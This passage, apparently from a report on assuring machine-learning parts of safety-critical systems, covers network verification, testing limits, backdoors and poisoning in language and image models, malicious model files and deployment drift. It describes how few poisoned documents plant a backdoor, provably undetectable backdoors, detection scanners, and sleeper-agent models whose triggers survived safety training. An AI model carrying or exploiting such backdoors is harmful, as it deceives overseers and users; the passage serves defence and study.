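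1. It writes the situation as a range for each of the five inputs, and the forbidden advice as a condition on the outputs.
2. It works out the range of every unit, layer by layer. If a unit computes 2a − b and sets negative results to zero, and a and b both lie between 0 and 1, its output lies between 0 and 2.
3. If the final ranges rule out the forbidden advice, the property is proved.
4. If they don't, the ranges may just be too wide. A crude tool that meets a − a, with a between 0 and 1, puts the result between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. So the tool splits the problem into smaller ranges, or into one case where a unit is zero and another where it isn't, and tries again.
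5. It also searches for a counterexample, an actual encounter in which the network gives the forbidden advice. A single one refutes the property.

Each network has 300 units, whose states could in principle combine in 2³⁰⁰ ways, a 91-digit number. Verification is feasible only because good tools rule out most of these combinations in groups.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition includes 186 questions about ACAS Xu, covering four properties for all 45 networks and six more for one network each. The first researchers to try these questions needed between seconds and days for each, and never finished some of them. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per question, proving that the property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

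These proofs suit a buyer well, because the tool needs only the network's weights, whoever trained it. They also cover distances and speeds between the entries of a table, unlike the corrections in a Safety Net. But a network could satisfy all ten properties and still give poor advice in situations those properties don't cover.

#### Larger networks and smaller questions

Tools now handle much larger networks than these. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition. Its results include:

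| Network | Weights | Questions | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Indoor objects seen from a slightly moved camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| VGG16, a general image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

How hard a network is to verify depends as much on how developers designed and trained it, and on how much change in the input the proof must cover, as on its size. Verification produced a proof every time for the largest network here and never for the traffic sign networks. The camera test covered only tiny movements, about a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree, which is far less than a drone in a breeze moves between frames.

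The competition includes a simplified object detector, for which α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties. Each property is that the detector will still find the same object if the pixels of a particular picture change slightly. The pictures are only 52 pixels square. For text, one benchmark uses classifiers with about 4,000 weights. They sort sentences that a language model has already turned into numbers, so proofs about them don't cover the language model.

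Even with perfect tools, a detector would be harder to verify than ACAS Xu, because nobody can specify a person in terms of pixels. Engineers therefore prove that the detector's answer stays the same for images close to one picture. A thousand such proofs would show that the detector is stable around those thousand pictures, but they wouldn't cover an image unlike any of them, such as one of the man in grey clothes.

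The verification tool also becomes a trusted component, since a wrong proof could let a dangerous network through. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong answers or invalid counterexamples from eight of the 13 tools, including one from the winner. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. A longer-term aim of the competition is to require each tool to output a proof that another program can check. An assessor would then have to trust only the checker, just as Sha's sorting program needs only a simple test of the order.

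#### Training a network so that its behaviour can be proved

Verifying a finished network takes computing time but doesn't reduce accuracy, because the network stays the same. However, ordinary networks are often easy to fool, so there may be no useful guarantee to prove. Developers can instead train for certified robustness, which means reducing both the error on each picture and the worst error that could occur within a range around it.

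This does cost accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include six networks trained with some of the best current methods. Four of them sort the small pictures of a collection called CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as "ship" and "frog":

| Change allowed to each colour value (out of 255) | Network | Right on unchanged pictures | Right, and proved stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% |
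| 2 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| 8 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| 8 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% |

Good ordinary networks have classified more than 95% of these pictures correctly for years. Some of that advantage comes from better designs, but the loss in accuracy is still roughly ten points for a change too small to see and nearly 40 points for a change of 8. Only about a third of the answers in the lower half of the table are both correct and proved.

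The wide network in the second row is more accurate than the standard one, but α,β-CROWN completed proofs for fewer of its pictures. This is partly because the tool reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per picture on 14.3% of them. With unlimited time, the share proved might be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%. So developers who want a provable network may have to give up some accuracy to keep the proofs manageable.

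### Disclosing a model costs no accuracy

All the accuracy losses described so far come from replacing a model or training it differently. A supplier can show an auditor its weights, photographs or failure reports without changing the model's answers. If the owners of COMPAS had published their formula, no defendant's score would have changed.

Disclosure has other drawbacks, such as the risk of leaks, and a strict rule might lead the best supplier to sell elsewhere. But these drawbacks affect the supplier's business, not the model's accuracy. The objection that "transparency reduces accuracy" is reasonable when a buyer asks for a simpler model, but it doesn't apply when the buyer asks to see the training records.

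There is little evidence that inspectable models give up much accuracy in safety functions that work from a modest number of named measurements. Choosing doses, predicting when a part will wear out and deciding when to shut down a pump are mostly functions of this kind. As Rudin proposes, a supplier who offers an opaque model for such a job should have to show its advantage over an inspectable one. If a small network steers or gives advice from a few numbers, its maker can keep the network and prove its most important properties. Inspectable models do lose accuracy in functions that have to interpret images or language.

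The delivery drone has both kinds of function. The program that chooses between landing sites uses only a few measurements, so a readable version would probably be as accurate as an opaque one. If a network predicts motor failures from vibration and temperature, the maker could ask for proofs like those for aircraft parts, such as a proof that more wear never raises the predicted remaining life by more than a set amount.

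The detector is different because if a readable one missed two people in 100 instead of one, the drone would land on an occupied site twice as often.

The readable detector could still be the safer choice if the opaque one had a serious fault that reading would have revealed. Suppose the opaque detector misses half the people on snow, because its supplier took no winter photographs, and one emergency in 25 happens over snow. It would miss about 3% of people overall, which is worse than a readable detector that misses 2% everywhere. But the maker could also find the gap in the supplier's training records, and checking them would not add any misses. The maker could then have the opaque detector trained on snow as well, which might reduce its miss rate to 1% in all seasons.

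## Whether tests and inspection can find hidden faults and backdoors

The gap in the winter photographs was easy to find because an engineer reading the supplier's records would think of snow. Tests also have to find faults that no one anticipated, and perhaps faults that someone planted. They work well against accidental faults as long as the safety target is modest. Their effectiveness against planted faults depends on who planted them and how.

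### What failure-free testing proves

Suppose the delivery drone's detector misses a person with probability p, and that it finds the person in every one of n test pictures. If the pictures are independent, the chance of such a perfect run is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence can rule out any p that would have made the perfect run less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies

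(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A test of 300 pictures without a miss supports a miss rate below 1%, and a test of 3,000 supports a rate below 0.1%. If the detector misses one person, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of pictures, so the tester needs about 470 pictures to support the 1% figure.

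A drone maker can do this much testing, but not enough to show that a drone meets the usual aviation target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. That would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one drone. A fleet of 1,000 drones flying day and night would need about 342 years.

Two papers from 1993 drew the consequences for software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that nobody can measure such low failure rates by testing. Running several separately written programs side by side doesn't solve the problem, because it would take just as much testing to show that they fail independently. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what a tester should believe after a perfect run. Suppose that every failure rate λ seemed equally likely beforehand. After t hours without a failure, the probability density of λ is t × e^(−λt),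 and the chance of surviving another t hours is

∫ t e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. A much stronger claim is justified only if there were good reasons for confidence before the test started, such as a very simple design or a mathematical proof.

All this assumes that the test inputs are independent and resemble the inputs the system will receive in service. Three thousand frames from one flight over one park are closer to a single trial than to 3,000 independent ones. Even with a perfect score on summer pictures, the miss rate in snow could be high.

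### Why planted faults escape the tests

A backdoor is behaviour that somebody plants in a model to appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Suppose an attacker has made the drone's detector report clear ground wherever it sees a certain pattern of coloured squares. No ordinary photograph of the town contains the pattern, so the detector could pass a million tests on such photographs. The 3/n rule would still hold, because the detector would fail on fewer than three in a million ordinary photographs. But the attacker decides when the pattern appears, so the failure rate on ordinary photographs can't be used to estimate the danger.

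Guessing the trigger is hardly practical either. A language model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has 27 trillion possible three-token triggers. Trying them all at a million per second would take about ten months, and the trigger might be longer than three tokens.

### How little poisoned data is enough

An attacker who can't change a model directly may still be able to add bad examples to its training data, which is called data poisoning. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. Under that assumption, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant far more of it.

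Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave larger models more text, as developers normally do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a behaviour that is harmless and easy to measure.

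One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to plant a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size tested, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. If the other documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, a reviewer who read 10,000 randomly chosen training documents would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

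In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. When the researchers fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

The study tested models only up to 13 billion weights, although Banerjee and Aarne take it to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. Producing gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complex behaviour would take more documents. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a product. None of the models processed images, so the figure of 250 documents can't be applied to the drone's base model, although that model's developer may also have collected its training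 pictures from websites that strangers can edit.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Someone dishonest who trains a model has more options than a stranger who edits web pages. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company could build in a backdoor, then charge each customer to learn which small details to change to get a loan approved. The paper proves that in some cases the bank could never detect the backdoor.

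More exactly, the trainer keeps a secret key. Whoever has the key can take any input, change it slightly and reverse the model's answer. Without the key, no test that finishes in a reasonable time will reveal the backdoor. The paper contains two main results, which differ in what the examiner may look at:

| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| Models it covers | Any classifier | Two simple kinds of network, with one hidden layer of largely random weights |
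| What the examiner can use | Queries only | All the weights and the training data |
| What the examiner can't do | Find any input on which the backdoored model and the honest one differ | Tell the backdoored model from an honest one |
| What the proof assumes | Some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse | Certain problems, such as one about lattices that underlies newer encryption, are infeasible to solve |
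| What an outsider learns from one triggered input | Nothing that helps to make another | How to trigger the backdoor on any input |

The black-box result relies on digital signatures, so using the backdoor without the key is as hard as forging a signature. An examiner who could read the weights might notice the extra machinery, which the researchers did not try to hide, but still couldn't work out an input that triggers it. This is a stronger argument for white-box access than the experiments with human and AI auditors provided, because the hidden objective in the 2025 auditing game needed no secret trigger and auditors had a chance of seeing its effects in ordinary use.

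In the white-box result, the trainer uses the agreed data and method and tampers only with the random numbers. A complete record of the training data would therefore not reveal the backdoor. To prevent this, the client would also have to supply the random numbers or have several parties generate them together.

However, nobody has proved the white-box result for anything like the drone's detector, which has many layers, all of them trained. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that kind of training. For a modern detector or language model, the theorem shows that queries alone can't rule out a backdoor, but it doesn't show that inspecting the weights can't find one.

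### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a buyer might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, and compares this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

Their method is easiest to see with a program that adds numbers up to 99 and drops the hundreds, so that 77 + 73 gives 50. Suppose the program is wrong for 15% of inputs, and that somebody has made sure that 20 + 30 is among them. The user can get the right answer without ever asking for 20 + 30:

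1. Pick a random number, say 57.
2. Ask the program for 20 + 57, which is 77.
3. Ask it for 30 − 57, which is −27, or 73 after adding 100.
4. Ask it for 77 + 73, which gives 50.
5. Repeat with other random numbers and take the most common answer.

Each attempt uses three random-looking questions, each with a 15% chance of a wrong answer, so the attempt succeeds at least 55% of the time. After enough attempts, the right answer is almost certain to be the most common. The saboteur can't prevent this without making the program wrong so often that ordinary tests would expose it.

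This works because addition lets the user rebuild one answer from answers to unrelated questions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose right answers are close to those given by a linear or polynomial formula, or by certain other functions such as shallow decision trees. A buyer with such a task could often use a readable model instead. Nobody knows how to use a detector's answers about unrelated photographs to work out whether there is a person in a given photograph.

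An alternative that does apply to photographs is to run the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. The 2022 paper proved that this neutralises a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker can change the input. The later paper explains that it can still fail, because an attacker who targets one particular input can corrupt the model's answers for all nearby inputs, which makes the average wrong too.

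### What TrojAI found

The theorem describes what an ideal attacker could do. The largest body of evidence on how well detectors work in practice comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. In each round, NIST trained many models, planted backdoors in some, and ran the competing teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen.

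The teams settled on two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the model's weights. It is fast, but it needs a set of similar models to learn from and gets worse as models get larger. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour, searching for a small change that pushes many different inputs towards the same wrong answer. It takes much more computing but did better overall.

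These are the best scores that trigger inversion achieved. The measure is the AUC, as in the comparison of court records, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector:

| Kind of model | Best score |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers, four rounds in 2020 and 2021 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Image classifiers, 2022 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, 2022 and 2023 | 0.96 and 0.93 |
| Text models for tasks such as judging sentiment, 2021 and 2022 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
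| Models that detect malicious network traffic, 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, 2024 | 1.00 |

The object detectors are the closest to the drone's, and 0.93 is a useful score. Weight analysis reached only 0.75 on object detectors.

The perfect score on language models is less impressive than it looks, because every trigger in that round was a fixed phrase that produced a fixed response, and the backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Such backdoors are still useful to an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly. In an earlier round with smaller text models, weaker backdoors had hardly affected the detectors, so it's hard to say how general the problem is.

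Detectors also tended to overfit to the models in their own round. They worked well on new model designs but were extremely sensitive to training details such as the learning rate. The drone maker doesn't know its supplier's learning rate and has no set of similar models, half of them poisoned, on which to tune a detector.

False alarms persisted throughout the programme. Some came from models that had no backdoor but had learned shortcuts from their data, such as connecting cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. A security investigator counts a natural trojan as a false alarm because nobody planted it, but to a safety engineer it is a real fault. If a model fails to detect people on snow, it hardly matters whether the cause was sabotage or a supplier's carelessness. Trigger inversion may therefore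 be worth running even on a model from a fully trusted supplier.

### Scanners for open-weight language models

Several groups published scanners in 2026 for language models whose weights anyone can download. The best known is Microsoft's, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) present in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They found that models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, and that a trigger changes a model's internal attention patterns and outputs in distinctive ways. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner gets the model to repeat memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments, and ranks them by how strongly they produce those changes. It needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or planted behaviour, but it needs the weights, so it can't examine a model that runs only on its owner's servers.

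*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and none of 13 clean models. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from case to case, the scanner found a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

Finding no false alarms in 13 models is encouraging, but by the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, it shows only that the false alarm rate is below about 21%, with 95% confidence.

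The scanner also depends on the model repeating its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this with a backdoor triggered by a subject rather than a phrase, in this case an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The test covered only the scanner's first step, and the paper's own method did make that one text stand out. Still, triggers defined by meaning seem hard to find in general. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for such triggers already knowing the planted behaviour, and they succeeded with toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

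Two papers from November 2026 show how much a detector's results depend on the clean models used for comparison. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. It caught every backdoor in the paper, but it also flagged two of six clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers corrected for the size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run. With so few clean models, that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 39%. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* labelled clean models "suspicious" because it had found anomalies in them but no harmful behaviour. Its developers first tried it on eight models and haven't established how often it misses a backdoor or raises a false alarm.

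False alarms matter most when backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 on a public hub has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoors and flags 5% of clean models. In a batch of 1,000, it would flag about 50 clean models and at most one backdoored one, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be genuine. A buyer with several good models to choose from can reject any that the scanner flags, but a buyer with only one suitable supplier needs to confirm the alarm, ideally by finding the trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* is a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. It finds that some techniques can flag poisoned models, but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself.

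Inspection is much easier once somebody knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used features inside two models to separate prompts with a known trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. It may be possible to detect when a backdoor activates even without knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes experiments in which simple classifiers, trained on a model's activations for generic pairs of prompts, did this with an AUC above 0.99. A maker could use such a classifier as a run-time monitor, though the experiments used language models that the researchers had poisoned themselves.

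### Whether the theorem and the scanners conflict

Kaneko (2026) explains in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* how some backdoors can be provably undetectable even though scanners catch many others.

A backdoor planted by poisoning data can't be both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct. The attacker can teach the model to recognise the trigger only through labelled examples. If training can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with just as many can train another model to learn it too.

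Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and a secret rule determined which lists were triggers. In one version, the rule depended on a single secret position in the list. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, and both sides scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

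In the undetectable backdoors of 2022, the trainer changes the model directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training, so the model never has to learn the trigger rule from examples. Most of the backdoors that scanners have been tested on were learned from examples. A clean scan of the drone's base model is therefore better evidence against a backdoor planted by a stranger who edited web pages than against one planted by a dishonest developer or by an intruder who replaced the weights on the hub.

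Even against poisoning, Kaneko's defender needs examples of the trigger, and the drone maker might not have any until after a crash. In one experiment, he gave the defender a trigger-inversion tool instead of real examples. The tool worked as well as real examples when the trigger was one piece of text, or two that had to appear together. With more pieces, up to eight, the defender needed more samples, and with ten it usually failed.

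Learned backdoors may also be less specific to their trigger than cryptographic ones, which would make them easier to find. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off the harmful behaviour. But Souly and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models mostly ignored phrases similar to the trigger, so testers can't rely on such phrases to reveal a backdoor.

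In practice, scanners fail for reasons unrelated to cryptography, such as a trigger defined by meaning or a backdoor that works only some of the time. Better scanners may overcome these problems. The theorem matters more for what a supplier can promise, because it means no scanner can certify in general that a model from an untrusted trainer is free of backdoors.

### What the buyer's own fine-tuning removes

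Further training sometimes erases a backdoor that a buyer can't find. When Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text gradually weakened it. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, in ways they couldn't explain.

Other backdoors have survived further training. According to Reese and colleagues, BadNets, the first study of backdoors in image classifiers, found that they could persist through retraining for a new task. The drone's supplier made its detector by this kind of retraining, so a backdoor in the base model might still be there. Reese and colleagues also describe the "sleeper agents" that researchers at Anthropic trained in 2024, language models that behaved well until a trigger appeared. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against attacks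 sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, in theory, anyone can rebuild a network so that ordinary training doesn't change it at all. A buyer would notice that fine-tuning had no effect, but most natural versions of their signature-based backdoor also survive such training.

Methods designed to remove backdoors do better than ordinary fine-tuning. TrojAI scored them by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success they eliminated by the share of the model's ability they preserved. One method for image classifiers, which corrects the model's activations as it runs, scored 0.94. The best score for language models was about 0.52, which could mean that the backdoor still worked nearly half as often as before in an otherwise undamaged model.

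Newer results for language models look better. Locphylax, a method from Lin (2026), plants known triggers so that the unknown backdoor's internal pattern clusters with theirs, then trains the model to respond normally. It cut the average attack success rate to 4.41% and changed the model's ordinary performance by no more than 0.5%. Whether 4.41% is low enough depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt independently had that chance of working, an attacker who made 16 attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

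Fine-tuning can also trigger a backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which this happens, so a model that behaves well when the buyer scans it could start to misbehave after the buyer fine-tunes it. The buyer should therefore repeat the tests and the scan after fine-tuning. These checks would still miss a fault that a compiler adds later, when it prepares the model for the drone's chip.

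## Whether the model that was examined is the model that runs

Testers, auditors and verification tools usually examine a file of weights on a computer with a large graphics processor. The delivery drone runs a version of those weights that its maker has converted to another format, rounded, compiled for a small chip and installed alongside the chip maker's library. Each step can change the detector's answers, even if everyone involved is honest.

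| Step | What happens | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | Software opens the model file and rebuilds the network in memory | The file may run code of its own on the computer |
| Conversion | A program rewrites the network in another format | The two formats may define an operation differently |
| Quantisation | A program stores the weights with fewer bits | Nearly every weight moves slightly |
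| Compilation | A compiler merges and reorders the calculations to suit one chip | The rounding, and anything a compiler bug affects |
| Numerical kernels | Short routines carry out the multiplications and sums | The order of the additions |
| Hardware | The chip does the arithmetic | How many digits it keeps along the way |
| Remote service | A provider does all of the above | Anything, including which model answers |

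### Model files that run code

Some model files contain instructions as well as numbers. The best-known format of this kind is Pickle, which the programming language Python uses to save objects. A Pickle file lists the steps for rebuilding an object, and a step can call almost any function on the computer. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the file calls the function that runs operating system commands and passes it a command the attacker chose. The command runs as soon as somebody opens the file, before the model has processed any input.

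Newer formats such as Safetensors hold only numbers and a description of their layout, but Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues checked 10,023 popular repositories created on Hugging Face, the largest public hub, in the year to June 2026. They found Pickle files in 9.3% of them, including some from Nvidia, IBM and OpenAI.

A scanner inspects such a file before anyone opens it. The researchers compared their own scanner, DITTO, with three older ones on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones. The error rates below count only the files that each scanner managed to read:

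| Scanner | Files read | False alarms | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The older scanners mostly judge a file by the names of the functions it fetches, although harmless models often fetch the same functions as malicious ones. DITTO works out what the file would do with each function, without running it, and a language model then judges whether this looks like an attack. DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious files when the researchers substituted GPT-4.1-nano, but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An attacker might also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO withstood one such attempt, but its developers don't rule out that a better one could succeed.

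*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that opens a model and monitors what the model does to the computer. Loading a model normally involves only a few kinds of action, such as reading the model's own file and reserving memory. The tool flags everything else, such as a new network connection, so it doesn't need to know the file format or the method of attack. It caught all 31 attacks that the researchers built or borrowed, including several on a format designed to be safe.

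They also loaded 77,974 files from Hugging Face. The tool flagged 23, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all were malicious. They did not inspect the rest, so nobody knows how many malicious files the tool missed. On an older collection with 80 files labelled malicious, it missed 21, or 26.2%. Digregorio and colleagues reclassified those 21 as harmless, mostly because they only print a message, which left the tool with no misses. The reclassification is reasonable if the question is whether a file damages the computer. However, the tool has no defence against a file that detects the monitoring and does nothing harmful until the monitoring ends.

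The 23 malicious files are about one in 3,400. At that rate, DITTO would raise about 24 false alarms for every real attack, and PickleScan nearly 1,000. This is a serious problem for a hub with millions of files, but much less so for a drone maker that needs one detector. The maker can insist on a format that holds only numbers. If the supplier offers only Pickle, the maker can open the file once on an isolated computer, copy out the weights and discard the rest. Neither precaution would remove a backdoor in the weights, and these scanners don't look for one.

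### Conversion, rounding and compilation

Many converters use ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open format for describing a network's layers and weights. Two programs that use the same format can still implement an operation differently. Suppose the detector has to shrink a row of four pixels with brightness 0, 100, 0 and 100 to two pixels. A program that samples halfway between neighbouring pixels gets 50 and 50, while one that takes every second pixel gets 0 and 0. Both methods are accepted, but if the supplier trained the detector with the first and the drone uses the second, the detector will process images unlike those it was trained on.

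Quantisation changes the weights themselves. In a simple version with b bits per weight, where the largest weight has size m, the program computes a step size s and moves each weight w to the nearest multiple of it:

s = m / (2^(b−1) − 1)

w → s × round(w / s)

If m is 1, a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.299 with 8 bits and 0.286 with 4 bits. Storing weights with 8 bits instead of 32 takes a quarter of the memory, which matters on a small drone.

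Many of the small rounding errors cancel out, so average accuracy may barely change even if the detector starts to miss different people. Suppose it misses 100 people in 10,000 both before and after quantisation, but 30 of those it misses afterwards are people it found in the original tests. Its score is the same, but if most of those 30 are children, the drone has become more dangerous to children. Mathematical proofs about a network apply only to the weights that the verification tool examined, so the maker has to repeat them after rounding.

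In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) measured how much rounding changes the output of language models. They compared the answers of five full-precision models with those of their 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, their statistical test was good at detecting the 8-bit and 4-bit versions but much worse at detecting the 16-bit ones. On a set of programming tasks, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B produced nonsense, including long rows of exclamation marks.

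A compiler can introduce errors that are in neither the weights nor the engineer's code, so examining the weights will not reveal them. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of such a fault in the software that runs its Claude models. The software used a fast routine to find the most probable candidates for the next token. The compiler had raised the precision of some calculations but not others, so two parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the best candidate.

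Thompson's attack needed a corrupted compiler, but an attacker can also exploit one that works correctly. Someone who knows how the compiler or quantiser will round numbers can, in principle, adjust the weights so that the model behaves normally when downloaded and misbehaves only after the buyer compiles or quantises it. A scan of the download may find nothing, because the bad behaviour doesn't exist yet.

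### What it costs to get the same answer twice

The order in which a computer adds numbers affects a finished model as well as a training run. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, describe a server that has to add up four numbers for each request. When there is only one request, the server splits the sum between two processing units to save time. When there are four, it gives each unit whole sums. With 100,000,000, 3, 3 and 3 in 32-bit arithmetic, the two methods give

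(100,000,000 + 3) + (3 + 3) = 100,000,008

((100,000,000 + 3) + 3) + 3 = 100,000,000

At this size the format can store only multiples of eight, so adding 3 has no effect but adding 6 does. The right answer is 100,000,009.

One customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. The difference is usually tiny, but a language model adds each token it produces to its own input, so one changed token can lead to a completely different answer.

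Changing the chip has a similar effect. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that different generations of Nvidia processors may use different routines for the same calculation. Their matrix units also round intermediate results differently, in ways Nvidia doesn't officially document. A detector that passed its tests on an office computer may therefore give slightly different scores on the drone.

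Inference engines can offer a deterministic mode, which is supposed to give identical results for identical requests. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four configurations of these modes in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used engines. They changed how the engine grouped requests, divided up prompts and reused earlier computation, then compared the outputs bit by bit. Three of the four configurations gave matching outputs every time with the model Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches in every kind of test with Gemma 3 4B.

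Qin and colleagues' own engine, Vosti, gave matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It also has a machine-checked proof that grouping and reuse can't change the result. The proof assumes the compiler is correct and holds only for one model, number format, compiler version and type of hardware. It does not show that the answers are right, since, as they point out, an engine that always returned zero would also be deterministic.

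Determinism can slow a busy server, because the routines that are fastest for one number of requests are slow for another. Zhao and colleagues found that fixing the order of the additions increased the time for one step of text generation from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. Across their tests, it reduced the number of requests a server could handle by up to 74%. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed determinism slowed the ten others running with it, and total output fell by 56%. Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, instead pads each group of requests to the same size during text generation, so the engine can keep its fast routines. Each step then took 32.6 milliseconds, about 1.7 times as long as with the ordinary method.

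The drone can avoid most of this overhead. Its detector processes one picture at a time, always at the same size and on the same chip, so the grouping never changes. If the library also uses the same routines every time, an accident investigator can replay the camera's recording on an identical drone and get the same scores the drone calculated in flight.

### Inference code that an assessor can follow

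Generating simple code for each network can make the software around a model easier to assess. ACETONE, a tool introduced in 2022 by researchers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and their partners, turns a trained network into plain C code. Each layer becomes a recognisable piece of code that uses a fixed amount of memory, so an engineer can compare it with the network's description and calculate the longest time it could take to run. This makes the inference code traceable, but not the weights. The main disadvantage is that the code runs slower than a chip maker's optimised library, so the approach suits a small network that advises on collisions better than a large detector.

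A working group in the ONNX project is also writing a safety-related profile, which will define a limited set of operations precisely enough for safety work. With an exact definition of resizing, for example, the supplier's software and the drone's could no longer use different pixels and both be correct, though they might still round differently.

Under aviation rules, the maker would have to qualify the compiler as a tool unless somebody checks its output. Qualifying a neural network compiler would be very hard, because it may be large and change often. Leaving the compiler untrusted and checking what it produces is usually easier, as in Sha's sorting example. But no short check can establish that a compiled network is right for every input, so the maker has to rely on tests.

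The tests should run on the drone's own chip, as EASA's concept paper already asks. The maker can also use them to find out how much of its earlier evidence still applies:

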